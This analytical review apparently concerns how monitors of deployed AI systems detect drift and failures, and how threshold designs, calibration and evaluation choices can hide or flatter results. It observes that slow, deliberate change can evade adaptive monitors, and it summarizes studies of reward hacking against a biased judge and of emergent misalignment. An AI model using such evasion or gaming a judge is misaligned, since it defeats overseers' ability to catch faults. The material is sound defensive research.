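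Even with an alarm at every step, the tracker raises its threshold by at most η(1 − α) per step, here 0.045. If scores climb faster than this, the threshold falls behind and eventually every score sets off an alarm.

### Why tolerating harmless drift hides faults

Atarmla argues that any monitor that has to tolerate slow harmless drift must miss some slow faults, though a different monitor might do better than the tracker. The argument assumes that the monitor receives only the scores, and that each score is the sum of a harmless drift, a fault and random noise that behaves the same way with or without a fault. It also assumes that when there is no fault and the harmless drift moves by at most *v* per step, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%.

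Suppose *v* is 0.001, and consider two deployments. In the first, the model gets worse, which raises the scores by 0.002 per step, but users' prompts get easier, which lowers them by 0.001. In the second, the model stays the same and the prompts get harder, which raises the scores by 0.001 per step. Both streams rise by 0.001 per step with the same noise, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish them. The promise limits the chance of an alarm to 5% in the second deployment, so the chance is also at most 5% in the first, where the model is getting worse.

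Waiting longer doesn't help. After 10,000 steps, the fault has added 20 standard deviations to the scores. Harmless drift has offset 10 of those, and the other 10 look like drift that the monitor must tolerate. The same construction hides any fault that moves the scores by at most 2*v* per step. It also applies to e-processes, because their guarantee limits false alarms and cannot add information that the scores lack. Someone who wanted to avoid detection could therefore, in principle, do so by making changes slowly.

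The preprint describes every fault up to a speed of 2*v* as invisible, but its proof establishes this only when a harmless drift moves against the fault. If nothing else is changing, the proof covers only faults up to *v*, because those look exactly like tolerated drift. A fault that rises by 1.5*v* makes the scores rise faster than any tolerated drift can. A monitor that knows the starting level could subtract the fastest tolerated drift and test whether an upward trend remains. With *v* = 0.001 and a 5% false-alarm rate, this test would detect the fault in about 44% of cases after 300 steps and 94% after 500.

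The guarantee against false alarms is also very demanding, since it covers every drift up to speed *v*, however unlikely. An operator may know that harmless drift rarely continues in one direction for long, and may accept more false alarms when it does. Atarmla acknowledges that detection on average may then be possible. A limit on the total drift also helps. If harmless changes never move the scores by more than one standard deviation in total, they can hide a fault of at most two standard deviations.

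Data other than the scores can also distinguish the two deployments. As the model got worse, random audits of outcomes would find more failures, and weekly probes with fixed prompts might too.

A tracker comes with no explicit guarantee about harmless drift, but its step size determines how much drift it absorbs. With η = 0.05, any drift of up to 0.0005 per step changes the long-run alarm rate by at most one percentage point. If the operator treats everything within one point of the target as normal, the argument applies with *v* = 0.0005. That speed comes from the monitor's step size rather than from any knowledge of the users. Halving the step size halves the speed but doubles the number of false alarms after a harmless jump.

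### The boiling-frog experiments

Slow faults can also escape a monitor that doesn't adapt. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) trained software agents to control four simulated walking robots. For each robot, a second network predicted the next sensor readings, and the monitor's score was the size of the prediction error. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing error to the robot's velocity readings for up to 700 more. Three kinds of detector compared the scores with those from the normal period, using the average, the variance or a high percentile.

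The detection rate went from almost 0% to almost 100% over a narrow range of fault speeds. For one robot, the speed at which this happened varied from 0.0003 to 0.004 per step, depending on the detector's settings. Larger prediction networks made smaller errors but hardly changed that speed, because the main detector measured each error relative to normal variation.

Atarmla cites these experiments as an example of absorption, but the detectors' baseline stayed fixed, so no threshold moved up with the fault. The slowest faults probably stayed within the noise until the run ended. At 0.0003 per step, the readings were off by only 0.21 after 700 steps, and a longer run might have revealed the fault.

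One robot, a single-legged hopper, often fell before any detector responded. At a fault speed of 0.05, it fell after an average of 25 steps, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The robot was unstable even with almost no fault, falling in about half of those runs.

Every detector missed an error that swung up and down instead of growing. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling out. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score is a squared error, so deviations in either direction can raise it. The swings also never exceeded 0.5, whereas an error that grew steadily by 0.001 per step reached 0.7 by the end of a run.

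Hong also reports that CUSUM, the running total of excesses over a reference value, had a false-positive rate above 95% when there was no drift. Hong attributes this to prediction errors that vary over a run even when nothing is wrong, whereas CUSUM assumes a stable process. However, Hong reports neither the reference value nor the alarm level, which largely determine how often a CUSUM chart raises false alarms. The result is a good reason to test CUSUM before using it on an unstable score, but it doesn't rule out CUSUM altogether.

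### A frozen reference beside the moving one

The simplest protection against absorption is to keep the original threshold alongside the tracker and record the share of scores that exceed it. In the example with a climb of 0.001 per step, that share reaches 39% after 1,000 steps, while the tracker's alarm rate is 12%. The operator can use the tracker for everyday alarms and review the share above the original threshold once a month.

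However, every lasting harmless change also raises the second count, and someone then has to find out what happened and decide whether to replace the reference. The frozen reference is consistent with the argument about tolerated drift, because it detects slow faults only by no longer tolerating slow harmless changes. The reweighting method of Prinster and colleagues is a compromise between a frozen and an adapting reference. It adjusts the reference for mild changes in the inputs, but only when those changes are visible in the inputs.

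Adding every new score to the reference contaminates it and weakens a conformal test martingale, but during a slow climb this does less harm than a moving threshold does. At the end of the climb to 8, a new score ranks above 93% of all earlier scores on average, so the martingale's bets still win. That percentage starts to fall only when the scores level off.

The contamination is worst when the change comes early. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a harmful change that was already present when monitoring began, and the martingales did not grow because their reference contained no normal data. Even when some normal data came first, the martingales detected a change that lowered accuracy by more than 10% in only a small fraction of the 50 runs. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove more generally that if a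 change happens at a fixed time and the stream continues, the normal scores become a negligible part of the reference and the test adapts to the new scores. A growing reference can work well for late changes if the test keeps starting new bets. In their simulation of a jump of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting the bets shortened the detection delay by a factor of about 350 for the latest change they tested.

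In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) never add later data to the reference. Their experiments confirmed that simply reusing a fixed reference produces too many false alarms, especially when the reference is small, because its sampling error can make the bets succeed even when the data haven't shifted.

Their correction is a penalty on every bet. They report that a fixed reference of more than about 500 scores gives faster detection than a growing one. The operator also has to choose a warm-up period, a maximum bet, a cutoff for ignoring small bets and a smoothing constant. Liu and colleagues later removed these settings but kept the penalty.

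Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the charge by calculating exactly what a fair bet is. A reference of *n* scores divides the number line into *n* + 1 intervals. If nothing has changed, the chance that new score number *t* falls in a given interval is

(1 + number of earlier new scores in that interval) / (*n* + *t*).

With nine reference scores, the first new score has a 1 in 10 chance of falling in the top interval. If three of the first ten new scores fall there, the chance for the next one is 4/20, or 20%. The chance rises because the repeated hits suggest that the interval is wider than average.

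Kuang and Xia tested the method on an image classifier that received severely corrupted pictures from the start, using the classifier's uncertainty as the score. The table gives the number of pictures each method needed to detect the corruption in 80% of trials.

| Pictures in the reference | Kuang and Xia | Growing reference | Shaer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
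| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

With 1,000 reference scores, the differences were much smaller. In nine simulations, the new method needed 10% to 23% fewer scores than Shaer and colleagues' method. Three of these simulations used gradual climbs, but the slowest climb rose by 0.015 standard deviations per score, 15 times as fast as the one in the table of alarm rates.

This method brings back some of the contamination. Because the formula treats repeated high scores as the result of a wide interval, the average gain from a bet falls in proportion to 1/(*n* + *t*), where *n* is the number of reference scores and *t* the number of new ones. With 1,000 reference scores, the gain halves after about 1,000 new ones. The guarantee against false alarms is also an average over all the references the operator could have drawn, so an operator with an unrepresentative reference may face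 a higher risk of false alarms.

Kuang and Xia also prove that no test can fully overcome a small reference unless it makes assumptions about the distribution of the scores. An endless stream can reveal the new distribution exactly but adds nothing to what the operator knows about the old one. For a lasting shift of μ standard deviations in normally distributed scores, the chance of ever detecting it is at most

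Φ(√*n* × μ − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the permitted false-alarm probability is 5%. With 100 reference scores, a shift of 0.1 goes undetected at least 74% of the time, however long monitoring continues. With 1,000, the minimum falls to about 6%.

Testing whether a frozen reference causes false alarms requires new data from normal traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of at most 1% for four safety classifiers, each with a frozen reference. But its test streams were random draws from the same 500 reference scores. A reference that misrepresents normal traffic would pass this test, because the streams would misrepresent it in the same way. The paper also doesn't prove that its guarantee holds when a monitor reuses one reference.

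### Comparing a short baseline with a long one

An operator can also compare recent data with a longer moving window. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe two such checks at a large US retailer. Every four hours, a language model rates how well a sample of product recommendations fits its context, from 1 to 10, and the system calculates the share of poor ratings. The first check compares each run with the last seven days and warns if the average rating is at least 1.5 points lower. The second looks for gradual decline by comparing the seven-day average with the 30-day average. A drop of 1 point in the average rating, or a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of poor ratings, triggers a warning. Twice either amount triggers a critical alert.

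Because both periods move, the second check measures how fast quality falls rather than how far it has fallen. Data from the last seven days are 3.5 days old on average, and data from the last 30 are 15 days old. If ratings fall steadily, the gap between the two averages equals 11.5 days of decline. Ratings have to fall by about 2.6 points a month for the gap to reach the 1 point needed for a warning. A fall of two points a month produces a gap of only 0.77, so there is no warning, although the average rating, which was 5.5 in one production run, would approach the bottom of the scale in just over two months. The share of poor ratings could likewise rise from 28% to 68% in two months without a warning.

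A sudden drop can also go unnoticed if nobody responds in time. A drop of 1.4 points is too small to trigger the first check. It would trigger the second about a week later, but only for about two days, because the lower ratings would then pull down the long average as well.

A longer baseline lets the check detect slower declines. With 90 days instead of 30, a fall of two points a month would produce a gap of almost 2.8 points. But the check would also react more to seasonal changes in what people buy, and it would take longer to become fully sensitive after launch. Nesen and colleagues describe their limits as initial choices by the operators and have not yet measured detection delays or false-alarm rates.

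The checks are meant to complement a fixed set of examples that the language model re-rates from time to time. Re-rating these examples can reveal a change in that model even if the average rating in production stays the same, but it cannot reveal a decline in the recommendations, because the examples never change.

### Watching the threshold

Even a slow climb in scores that barely changes the alarm rate must move a tracker's threshold, so the threshold's position shows how far the scores have moved. Using this as a warning sign is an inference from Atarmla's formulas, and the preprint did not test it directly.

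The preprint tested a closely related method, which checks the alarm rate over long windows. A few extra alarms raise the threshold, so fewer alarms follow. The alarm rate therefore varies much less than it would if alarms were independent. Over 800 steps without drift, its standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.06 from the usual formula for independent events.

An operator who uses the usual formula will dismiss many real increases as chance. In 40 simulated runs per setting, Atarmla compared a 13.2% limit based on that formula with a 12.0% limit based on the correct one. Neither limit raised a false alarm in 40 drift-free runs of 60,000 steps.

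| Alarm rate during the climb | Detected with the usual formula | Detected with the correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 0% | 100% |
| 11.6% | 12% | 100% |
| 12.0% | 97% | 100% |
| 13.2% | 100% | 100% |

An operator who knows how much noise to expect can therefore detect even the climb that raises the alarm rate only to 12%. The same formulas imply that when nothing changes, the difference between two threshold readings at least 800 steps apart has a standard deviation of about 0.16, however long the interval. A climb of 0.0001 per step raises the alarm rate to just 10.2%, but after 10,000 steps it has raised the threshold by 1, about six times that standard deviation.

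The only extra data this check needs is a record of the threshold at deployment. Harmless changes also trigger it, as they do with a frozen reference, and only further investigation can show whether the system has become worse. The figure of 0.16 assumes independent scores. If high scores tend to follow one another, the threshold moves further, so the operator should measure its normal movement over a long quiet period before setting a limit.

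## What goes wrong when a threshold is fitted to failures already known?

Every alarm limit, whether on a score, a trend or the movement of a tracker's threshold, has to come from past data. Operators often choose a limit that would have caught the failures they already know about. Such a limit usually performs better on those failures than it will on later ones, even without any drift.

### Choosing the cutoff on the cases used to report it

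Suppose an operator has scores from 20 harmless runs and sets the threshold just above the highest one. The monitor raises no false alarms on these runs, but it may on new ones. If the next harmless run comes from the same distribution, it is as likely as each of the other 20 to have the highest score of the 21, so it has a 1/21 chance, or about 4.8%, of exceeding the highest earlier score.

That figure is an average over all the samples the operator could have drawn, and an unlucky sample gives a threshold with a higher false-alarm rate. The true rate exceeds *p* only if all 20 runs scored below the level that a share *p* of harmless runs exceed. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 13.9%, so the operator can claim with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is at most about 14%.

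The same equation gives the number of runs needed for a stricter claim. To certify a rate of 5% with 95% confidence, 0.95ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4.

The operator therefore needs 59 harmless runs, the number that Gao's formula gave. If the threshold lies just above the second-highest score, so that one known run sets off a false alarm, the number rises to 93. If the operator tries ten monitors on the same runs and picks the one that looks best, the chance of error for each has to fall to 0.5% for the claim to hold, which takes 104 runs. All these numbers assume independent runs, and 59 attempts at the same task may give no more evidence than far fewer independent runs.

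The same arithmetic applies to known failures, which are usually scarcer. If the operator sets the threshold just below the lowest score of five known failures, the monitor catches all five. But on average it will miss one in six future failures, and the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 45%.

Searching for the best compromise between misses and false alarms also flatters a monitor. Take a useless one, whose scores have the same distribution for failed and harmless runs. The operator has *n* runs of each kind and picks the threshold with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The true gap is zero at every threshold, but counting the possible orders of the 2*n* scores shows that the best apparent gap averages

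(4ⁿ / *C* − 1) / (2*n*),

where *C* is the number of ways to choose *n* items from 2*n*. This comes to 31 percentage points with five runs of each kind, 17 with 20 and 8 with 100.

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) compared two groups of this size, using temperature records from ten beehives in northern Italy. Five hives had a mite infestation and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. They tested whether trends in statistics such as the variance could tell the two groups apart. AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.66, and the best indicator was a falling average temperature. With one value per hive, the AUROC of a useless indicator would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.19, so even the best result may be due to chance.

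They then chose the cutoff that best separated these same ten hives, a step they describe as exploratory, and looked for the first time the trend exceeded it for at least five days in a row. The alarm went off in all five collapsing hives, but also in all five survivors. With daily averages instead of readings every 20 minutes, it went off in three of the collapsing hives and again in every survivor.

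The usual precaution is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and report results on another. This removes the advantage of hindsight, but the result applies only to failures like those in the second set. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored models for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, may start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Every ten training steps, the monitor measured how far the model's activations had moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and harmlessness, and used this to predict the share of the model's answers that would be misaligned.

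The monitor missed only 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) from three data sets left out of calibration. But two of those data sets contained harmful professional advice, much like the medical data used for calibration. Nghiem and colleagues later calibrated the monitor without any harmful professional advice, and it missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints from such data. When they also left out a data set about extreme sports, it missed 68%.

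For two of the four models, the calibration data then contained no dangerous checkpoints, and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in the test. The monitor used a random forest, which predicts by averaging values from its training data, so it could not predict a share of misaligned answers higher than the highest in that data.

### Studying only systems that failed

Records of failures also leave out the cases in which nothing happened, which can make a warning sign look more reliable than it is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deployments failed, and scores rose beforehand in nine of them. If scores also rose in 20% of the other 990 deployments, only nine of 207 rises, or about 4%, preceded a failure.

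A warning sign can appear in the data from past failures even when the failures happened by chance. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept all conditions constant, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but some collapsed by chance. They selected 266 populations that had collapsed and ended each series just before the collapse, while the population was still above the critical size. They measured the trend in variance and autocorrelation with Kendall's τ. Many of the collapsed populations had a much higher τ than the simulations as a whole, although all followed the same rules. A second population model showed the same effect.

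A population that has shrunk tends to return to its normal size, so it can collapse by chance only if a quick series of losses takes it to the critical size. These losses make successive values similar and carry them far from the average. Autocorrelation and variance therefore rise at the end of the series, even though recovery has not slowed as it does before a real tipping point.

Weekly probes can produce the same illusion. Suppose someone investigates an AI system because its latest count of unsafe answers is the highest in eight weeks. If the system hasn't changed, the Mann-Kendall test with the settings used earlier raises a false alarm in 3% of all eight-week series, but in 12% of those whose last count is the highest.

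Boettiger and Hastings argue that the populations' collapse does not show the warnings were correct. In their account, a collapse was still unlikely at the time of the forecast because the population was under a strong pull back to its normal size. An alarm based on the same pattern would therefore often be false.

Leaving out the final losses would remove the bias, but the analyst would have to know the population's normal size to see where they began. If conditions really are getting worse, that size is changing too, and ending the series earlier could remove part of the signal. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of an approaching tipping point to each of the 266 series and found no false sign of deterioration in any of them. They warn that this does not make the model-based method immune to the bias. They recommend repeating experiments and keeping every run, whether or not the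 population collapses.

### Counting back from a known failure

Once the date of a failure is known, an analyst can search the preceding weeks for the earliest alarm. Suppose a monitor's alarms occur at random, once every 20 days on average. In the 30 days before a failure, there is a 78% chance of at least one alarm, and the first such alarm comes an average of 19 days before the failure. If the analyst searches 60 days instead, the monitor appears to predict 95% of failures, with an average lead of 43 days.

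An evaluation can also count the detection of a failure already in progress as an early warning. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied language models that get stuck repeating themselves. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models and stopped any response that reached 4,096 tokens (word fragments). They defined the onset of a failure as the first token of the first loop. Every failed response in their data ran to the limit, so a rule that flags the last token of any response that reaches the limit has an almost perfect AUROC, even though the whole loop has already appeared by then.

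The table compares this rule with activation probes trained to raise an alarm before the onset, and with alarms placed at random. Each probe's threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of the healthy responses in a separate validation set, and the random alarms had the same allowance. The shares of early alarms cover only loops that set off an alarm, which nearly every loop did with the activation probes.

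| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule, AUROC | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.9995 |
| Length rule, median first alarm | 3,276 tokens after onset | 2,958 after | 3,688 after |
| Activation probe, AUROC | 0.9994 | 0.9986 | 0.9916 |
| Activation probe, median first alarm | 172 tokens before onset | 137 before | 108 after |
| Activation probe, first alarm before onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
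| Random alarms, first alarm before onset | 25% | 34% | 17% |

The length rule had the highest AUROC of any method De Negri and colleagues tested on Llama and Mistral, although it never gives a warning. The activation probes did give genuine warnings on Apertus and Llama, but on Mistral the probe is useful mainly for stopping a loop that has already begun.

AUROC cannot show this difference because it is computed from each response's highest token score, wherever that token is. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 kinds of activation probe by AUROC and by the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that each probe flagged. The two rankings agreed only weakly (Kendall's τ = 0.33).

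Counting flagged tokens before the onset can also overstate gains in early detection. On Apertus, retraining part of a copy of the model together with the activation probe raised the share of flagged tokens in this window from 19% to 52%. But the share further back also rose, from 6% to 35%, and the share of loops with an alarm before the onset rose only from 66% to 70%.

An activation probe may also have done well partly by tracking response length, because loops on Apertus and Llama usually began after the point where healthy responses had ended. Jadhav and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by comparing robot runs only up to the time when the shortest one ended.

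Medical alarms show the same pattern. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Kamran and colleagues of a sepsis model from the software company Epic. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before clinicians had ordered the first relevant test or treatment. Its predictions seem to have depended partly on clinicians' own suspicions.

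In the beehives, some alarms came several weeks before a marked change in the hive's temperature. The median lead was 23 days in hives that collapsed, based on the dates that Proverbio and colleagues report. But the surviving hives had this change too, mostly in mid-October, with a median lead of 19 days. The exact dates of collapse are unknown, so nobody can calculate how long before collapse the alarms came, which is what would matter to a beekeeper.

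Nghiem and colleagues counted lead time more strictly. In the 24 training runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the model crossed the danger line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The median lead time was zero. They recommend the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full evaluation rather than as an advance warning.

The monitor also flagged five checkpoints that were still below the danger line, all in runs that crossed it later. It is reasonable to call these early warnings instead of false alarms only because the monitor flagged nothing in the 12 runs that stayed safe. Even so, 12 independent runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 22% per run.

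### Deciding afterwards what counts as a failure

Error rates and lead times both depend on the threshold that separates normal from failed. Nghiem and colleagues called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the model's answers to 72 questions were misaligned, and the monitor raised an alarm if it predicted more than 6%. The table shows what happened on the calibration data when they moved this threshold.

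| Danger line | Dangerous checkpoints | Missed by the monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 227 | 18.9% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 188 | 16.0% | 1.4% |
| 6% | 167 | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 153 | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 114 | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 75 | 38.7% | 1.8% |

Raising the cutoff for a dangerous checkpoint from 5% to 6% misaligned answers reduced the number of missed checkpoints from about 30 to 14, although the monitor's predictions stayed the same. If all 72 answers can be scored, four misaligned answers make 5.6%, so a checkpoint with four counts as dangerous under the 5% cutoff but not under the 6% one. At a true rate of 6%, the measured share has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so repeating the questions could change the classification of many checkpoints near the cutoff.

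The 5% line had a slightly better combined score for precision and detection, but Nghiem and colleagues chose 6% because the monitor missed fewer dangerous checkpoints there. They made this choice without looking at the held-out data sets and published the full comparison, so the 1.8% miss rate is a fair result for a 6% line. But the monitor's performance helped define what counted as dangerous. An operator who considers 5% dangerous should expect a different miss rate.

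The starting date of a gradual failure is even harder to determine. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn to get higher scores from a judge without getting better at the task. The judge was another language model, which they gave a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They recorded each score with and without the bonus. They defined the start of hacking as the first training step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the favoured feature had both passed a threshold.

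Neither measure has a natural threshold, so Wang and colleagues specified 12 pairs of thresholds in advance and used the most common starting step as the reference. In one run, all 12 pairs gave a start between steps 91 and 95. In another, the model adopted a three-part answer format only gradually, and the start ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the pair.

An AI agent that read the training logs estimated that hacking in the gradual run began at step 383. That is 82 steps late if hacking began at the reference date, step 301, and 60 steps early if it began at step 443. Over six runs, the agent's errors totaled 120 steps when measured from the reference dates, but only 11 when any date within the range given by the 12 pairs counted as correct. The agent had the lowest total by either measure.

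In the gradual run, however, which detector came closest depended on how the start was defined. With the start at step 301, a simple monitor that judged sampled steps separately came closest, choosing step 283. With the start at step 443, a general coding agent came closest, choosing step 437.

De Negri and colleagues define the onset of a loop as its first token, before a reader could notice any repetition. They point out that a later onset would make every alarm look earlier. A language model labelled the onsets, and people then checked them. In ten of the 139 confirmed loops from Apertus, the language model had put the onset between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late, so an alarm well inside the loop could count as a warning. Correcting the onsets lowered the share of tokens flagged just before the onset by up to 5 percentage points in the main test and up to 12 points on prompts from other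 sources.

### Replaying the past in order

A time-ordered replay removes much of this hindsight. The operator goes through the records from earliest to latest. At each step, the operator calculates the score and the threshold using only the data and outcomes that had arrived by then, records whether an alarm would have gone off, and never revises that decision.

Routine processing can introduce later data. A centred moving average uses future values, as does dividing every score by the highest score in the whole record. Wang and colleagues smoothed the measures that define the onset of hacking over five steps, including the next two, and divided the scores shown to the detectors by the run's largest. Their agent could also compare early training steps with late ones. This comparison is legitimate for finding out afterwards when hacking began, but it does not show that the agent would have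 detected the hacking in time to stop the training.

Proverbio and colleagues calculated trends from past data only. In simulations of a colony approaching collapse, the trends in variance and autocorrelation became significant after about 1,600 days of a 10,000-day series. In a one-year series, they never stayed significant for long. In the real hives, both statistics often rose, and someone who already knew which hives collapsed could easily have taken the rises for warnings.

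A replay cannot make up for a small number of failures. If three failures occurred and the monitor would have caught all three, the operator can be 95% confident only that it catches more than 37% of such failures. Replaying many designs and keeping the best one also brings back the original problem, because the operator has then used that history to choose the threshold. A replay also cannot show which failures the staff would have prevented if the alarms had been real.

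### Controls and equal false-alarm rates

False alarms can be measured only on runs without a failure, which are usually plentiful. The main comparison by Wang and colleagues covers only the six runs in which hacking occurred, so it gives no false-alarm rate for any detector. Two other training settings never produced hacking and could have served as controls. Controls need to be comparable to the failures in length, season and type of task, or the monitor may end up detecting those differences instead of the failures.

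Comparing detectors at different false-alarm rates can make a change in threshold look like a better monitor. The made-up monitor from the first section catches 80% of bad cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. With a lower threshold, it catches 90%, but its false-alarm rate rises to 11%. A report that gave only the detection rates would make the second version look better.

De Negri and colleagues avoided this by allowing every detector the same 5% false-alarm rate on validation data. The activation probes' false-alarm rate was 4.5% to 5.6% on new responses from the same sources, but fell below 1% on two sources not used in training or calibration. On those two sources, the main activation probes for Llama and Mistral raised their first alarm before the onset in only 20% and 12% of the loops they flagged. So detectors calibrated to the same false-alarm rate may have different rates in use.

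With few controls, even the comparison becomes unreliable. In *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, Mullett (2026) tested warning methods on stock-market crashes and on a simulated film recommender whose suggestions became less varied. He decided in advance to accept only detectors that raised alarms on 3% to 7% of the controls, and none did.

The market data had 38 controls. One false alarm among 38 is 2.6% and three are 7.9%, so only a detector with exactly two false alarms could qualify. If the controls are independent, a detector with a true false alarm rate of 5% has a 28% chance of producing exactly two, so the test would reject it nearly three times out of four.

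Mullett treats the film data, with 4,755 controls, as the decisive test. The configuration that came closest to passing, out of 105, raised alarms on 1.4% of controls and 11% of the cases in which variety collapsed. It failed because it raised too few false alarms. With that many controls, a method with a continuously adjustable threshold can normally be set to raise alarms on 5% of them. The result may reflect the settings Mullett tried more than the methods themselves.

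### Rules fixed in advance

Writing down the threshold, the search window and the definition of failure before the test prevents an operator from adjusting them to the results, but they can still be poor choices. Mullett also fixed a detector of his own in advance. It was set to raise an alarm only when three measures were all among the most extreme 5% of control values for three periods in a row. If the measures were independent, all three would be that extreme in only one control period in 8,000. The detector raised no alarm on any control or event in either data set.

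If no definition is clearly right, the operator can choose several in advance and report the result for each, as Wang and colleagues did with their 12 pairs. The spread of the results shows how much a lead time depends on the definition. If they span 142 steps, a claimed lead of 60 steps could be due to the choice of definition alone.

Rules fixed in advance also need new failures to test them. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 5% of failures, it must catch 59 independent failures in a row. At one failure a month, that would take almost five years. The operator would have to leave the monitor unchanged throughout, while the system and its users changed.

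Operators can instead produce failures on purpose, as Wang and colleagues did by giving the judge a known bias. This provides more failures and more controls, with a better record of when each failure began. But the results apply to real failures only if the deliberate ones are similar enough to them. Attempts to produce failures also don't always work, and two of the eight settings that Wang and colleagues designed to cause hacking did not cause any.

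## Do these designs beat a well-calibrated fixed threshold in tests on AI systems?

A fixed threshold has done surprisingly well within single runs of language models and agents, such as one conversation or one attempt at a task. Most tests cover this case, where the monitor has to flag a run that is going to end badly and starts afresh with the next one. An operator who watches a system for months has a different problem, because the runs may change over that time.

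### One threshold against a sequential test

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* makes the strongest case for a well-calibrated fixed threshold. After each step of an answer, a second model scores how likely the answer is to be unsafe or wrong. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this score exceeds the threshold. A correct answer counts as a false alarm if its score exceeds the threshold at any step.

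The study chooses the threshold in two ways, using runs with known outcomes. One controls the false-alarm rate on average over all the calibration samples the operator could have drawn. If *k* of *n* safe runs exceed the threshold, it requires

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The stricter way to set the threshold requires an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate to be at most α. With 200 safe runs and α = 5%, the plain quantile formula allows ten runs to exceed the threshold, the averaging rule allows nine, and the confidence bound used in the study allows only three at 95% confidence. The stricter threshold is therefore higher and misses more unsafe runs.

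The competing method comes from Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*. It applies the idea of an e-process to a single run, by calculating how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. To estimate this ratio, a separate logistic regression for each step predicts failure from all the scores up to that step. The evidence is then

*M* = odds of failure given the scores / odds of failure before any scores.

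In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, so the odds of failure were 1 to 9 at the start. If the regression gives a 50% chance of failure after step 4, *M* is 9. With α = 5%, the alarm goes off at *M* = 20, which corresponds to a 69% chance of failure. A weaker model, Mistral-7B, solved 26%, so the alarm for its runs goes off at a 98% chance of failure.

If the ratios were exact, Ville's inequality would guarantee the false-alarm rate. Because they are only estimates, Sadhuka and colleagues also offer a version that replaces 20 with a limit calibrated on successful runs. It records the highest *M* in each of these runs and picks a limit that few future successful runs should exceed. This limit is also a fixed threshold, calibrated in much the same way as the competing method's, but it applies to the evidence from all the scores so far rather than to the latest score. Neither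 method adjusts after deployment.

On mathematical problems, a model trained to check individual reasoning steps supplied the scores. Both fixed thresholds kept their false-alarm guarantees, but the e-valuator with the limit from Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral-7B. The calibrated e-valuator and the stricter fixed threshold caught about the same share of wrong solutions. The fixed thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, and the e-valuators much later. These averages cover only the failures each method caught, so catching a few extra failures near the end makes a method look slower.

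In tests on harmful output, which monitor caught the most depended on the data set. In conversations where people tried to provoke a model, the score came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. The calibrated e-valuator caught the most unsafe conversations, but no monitor using Llama Guard's scores caught as many as 80%. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the score came from a classifier trained for that data set, and the fixed thresholds caught the most, nearly all of the harmful exchanges. The fixed thresholds also raised alarms earlier on both data sets.

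The choice of score affected detection more than the choice of rule. When the study replaced the step checker with Mistral-7B's own token probabilities, which need almost no extra compute, detection at a 30% false-alarm target fell from over 90% to about 50%.

In all these experiments, the calibration and test runs came from the same distribution. The study therefore shows that a fixed threshold can be competitive when the distribution does not change, but it does not test drift.

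### A test that the fixed threshold lost

Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite in their own comparison, which covered three agents and six data sets of mathematical and factual questions. They used 20% of the runs for calibration and the rest for testing. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Failed runs flagged |
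|---|---|---|
| E-valuator, calibrated limit | 31% | 78% |
| E-valuator, limit from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Fixed threshold on the score, calibrated | 12% | 36% |
| Uncalibrated cutoff on the stated probability of success | 60% | 84% |

The calibrated fixed threshold flagged fewer than half as many failures as the e-valuator, but its false-alarm rate was also less than a third of the allowed rate. The table therefore does not compare the methods at equal false-alarm rates, and a lower threshold would have caught more failures.

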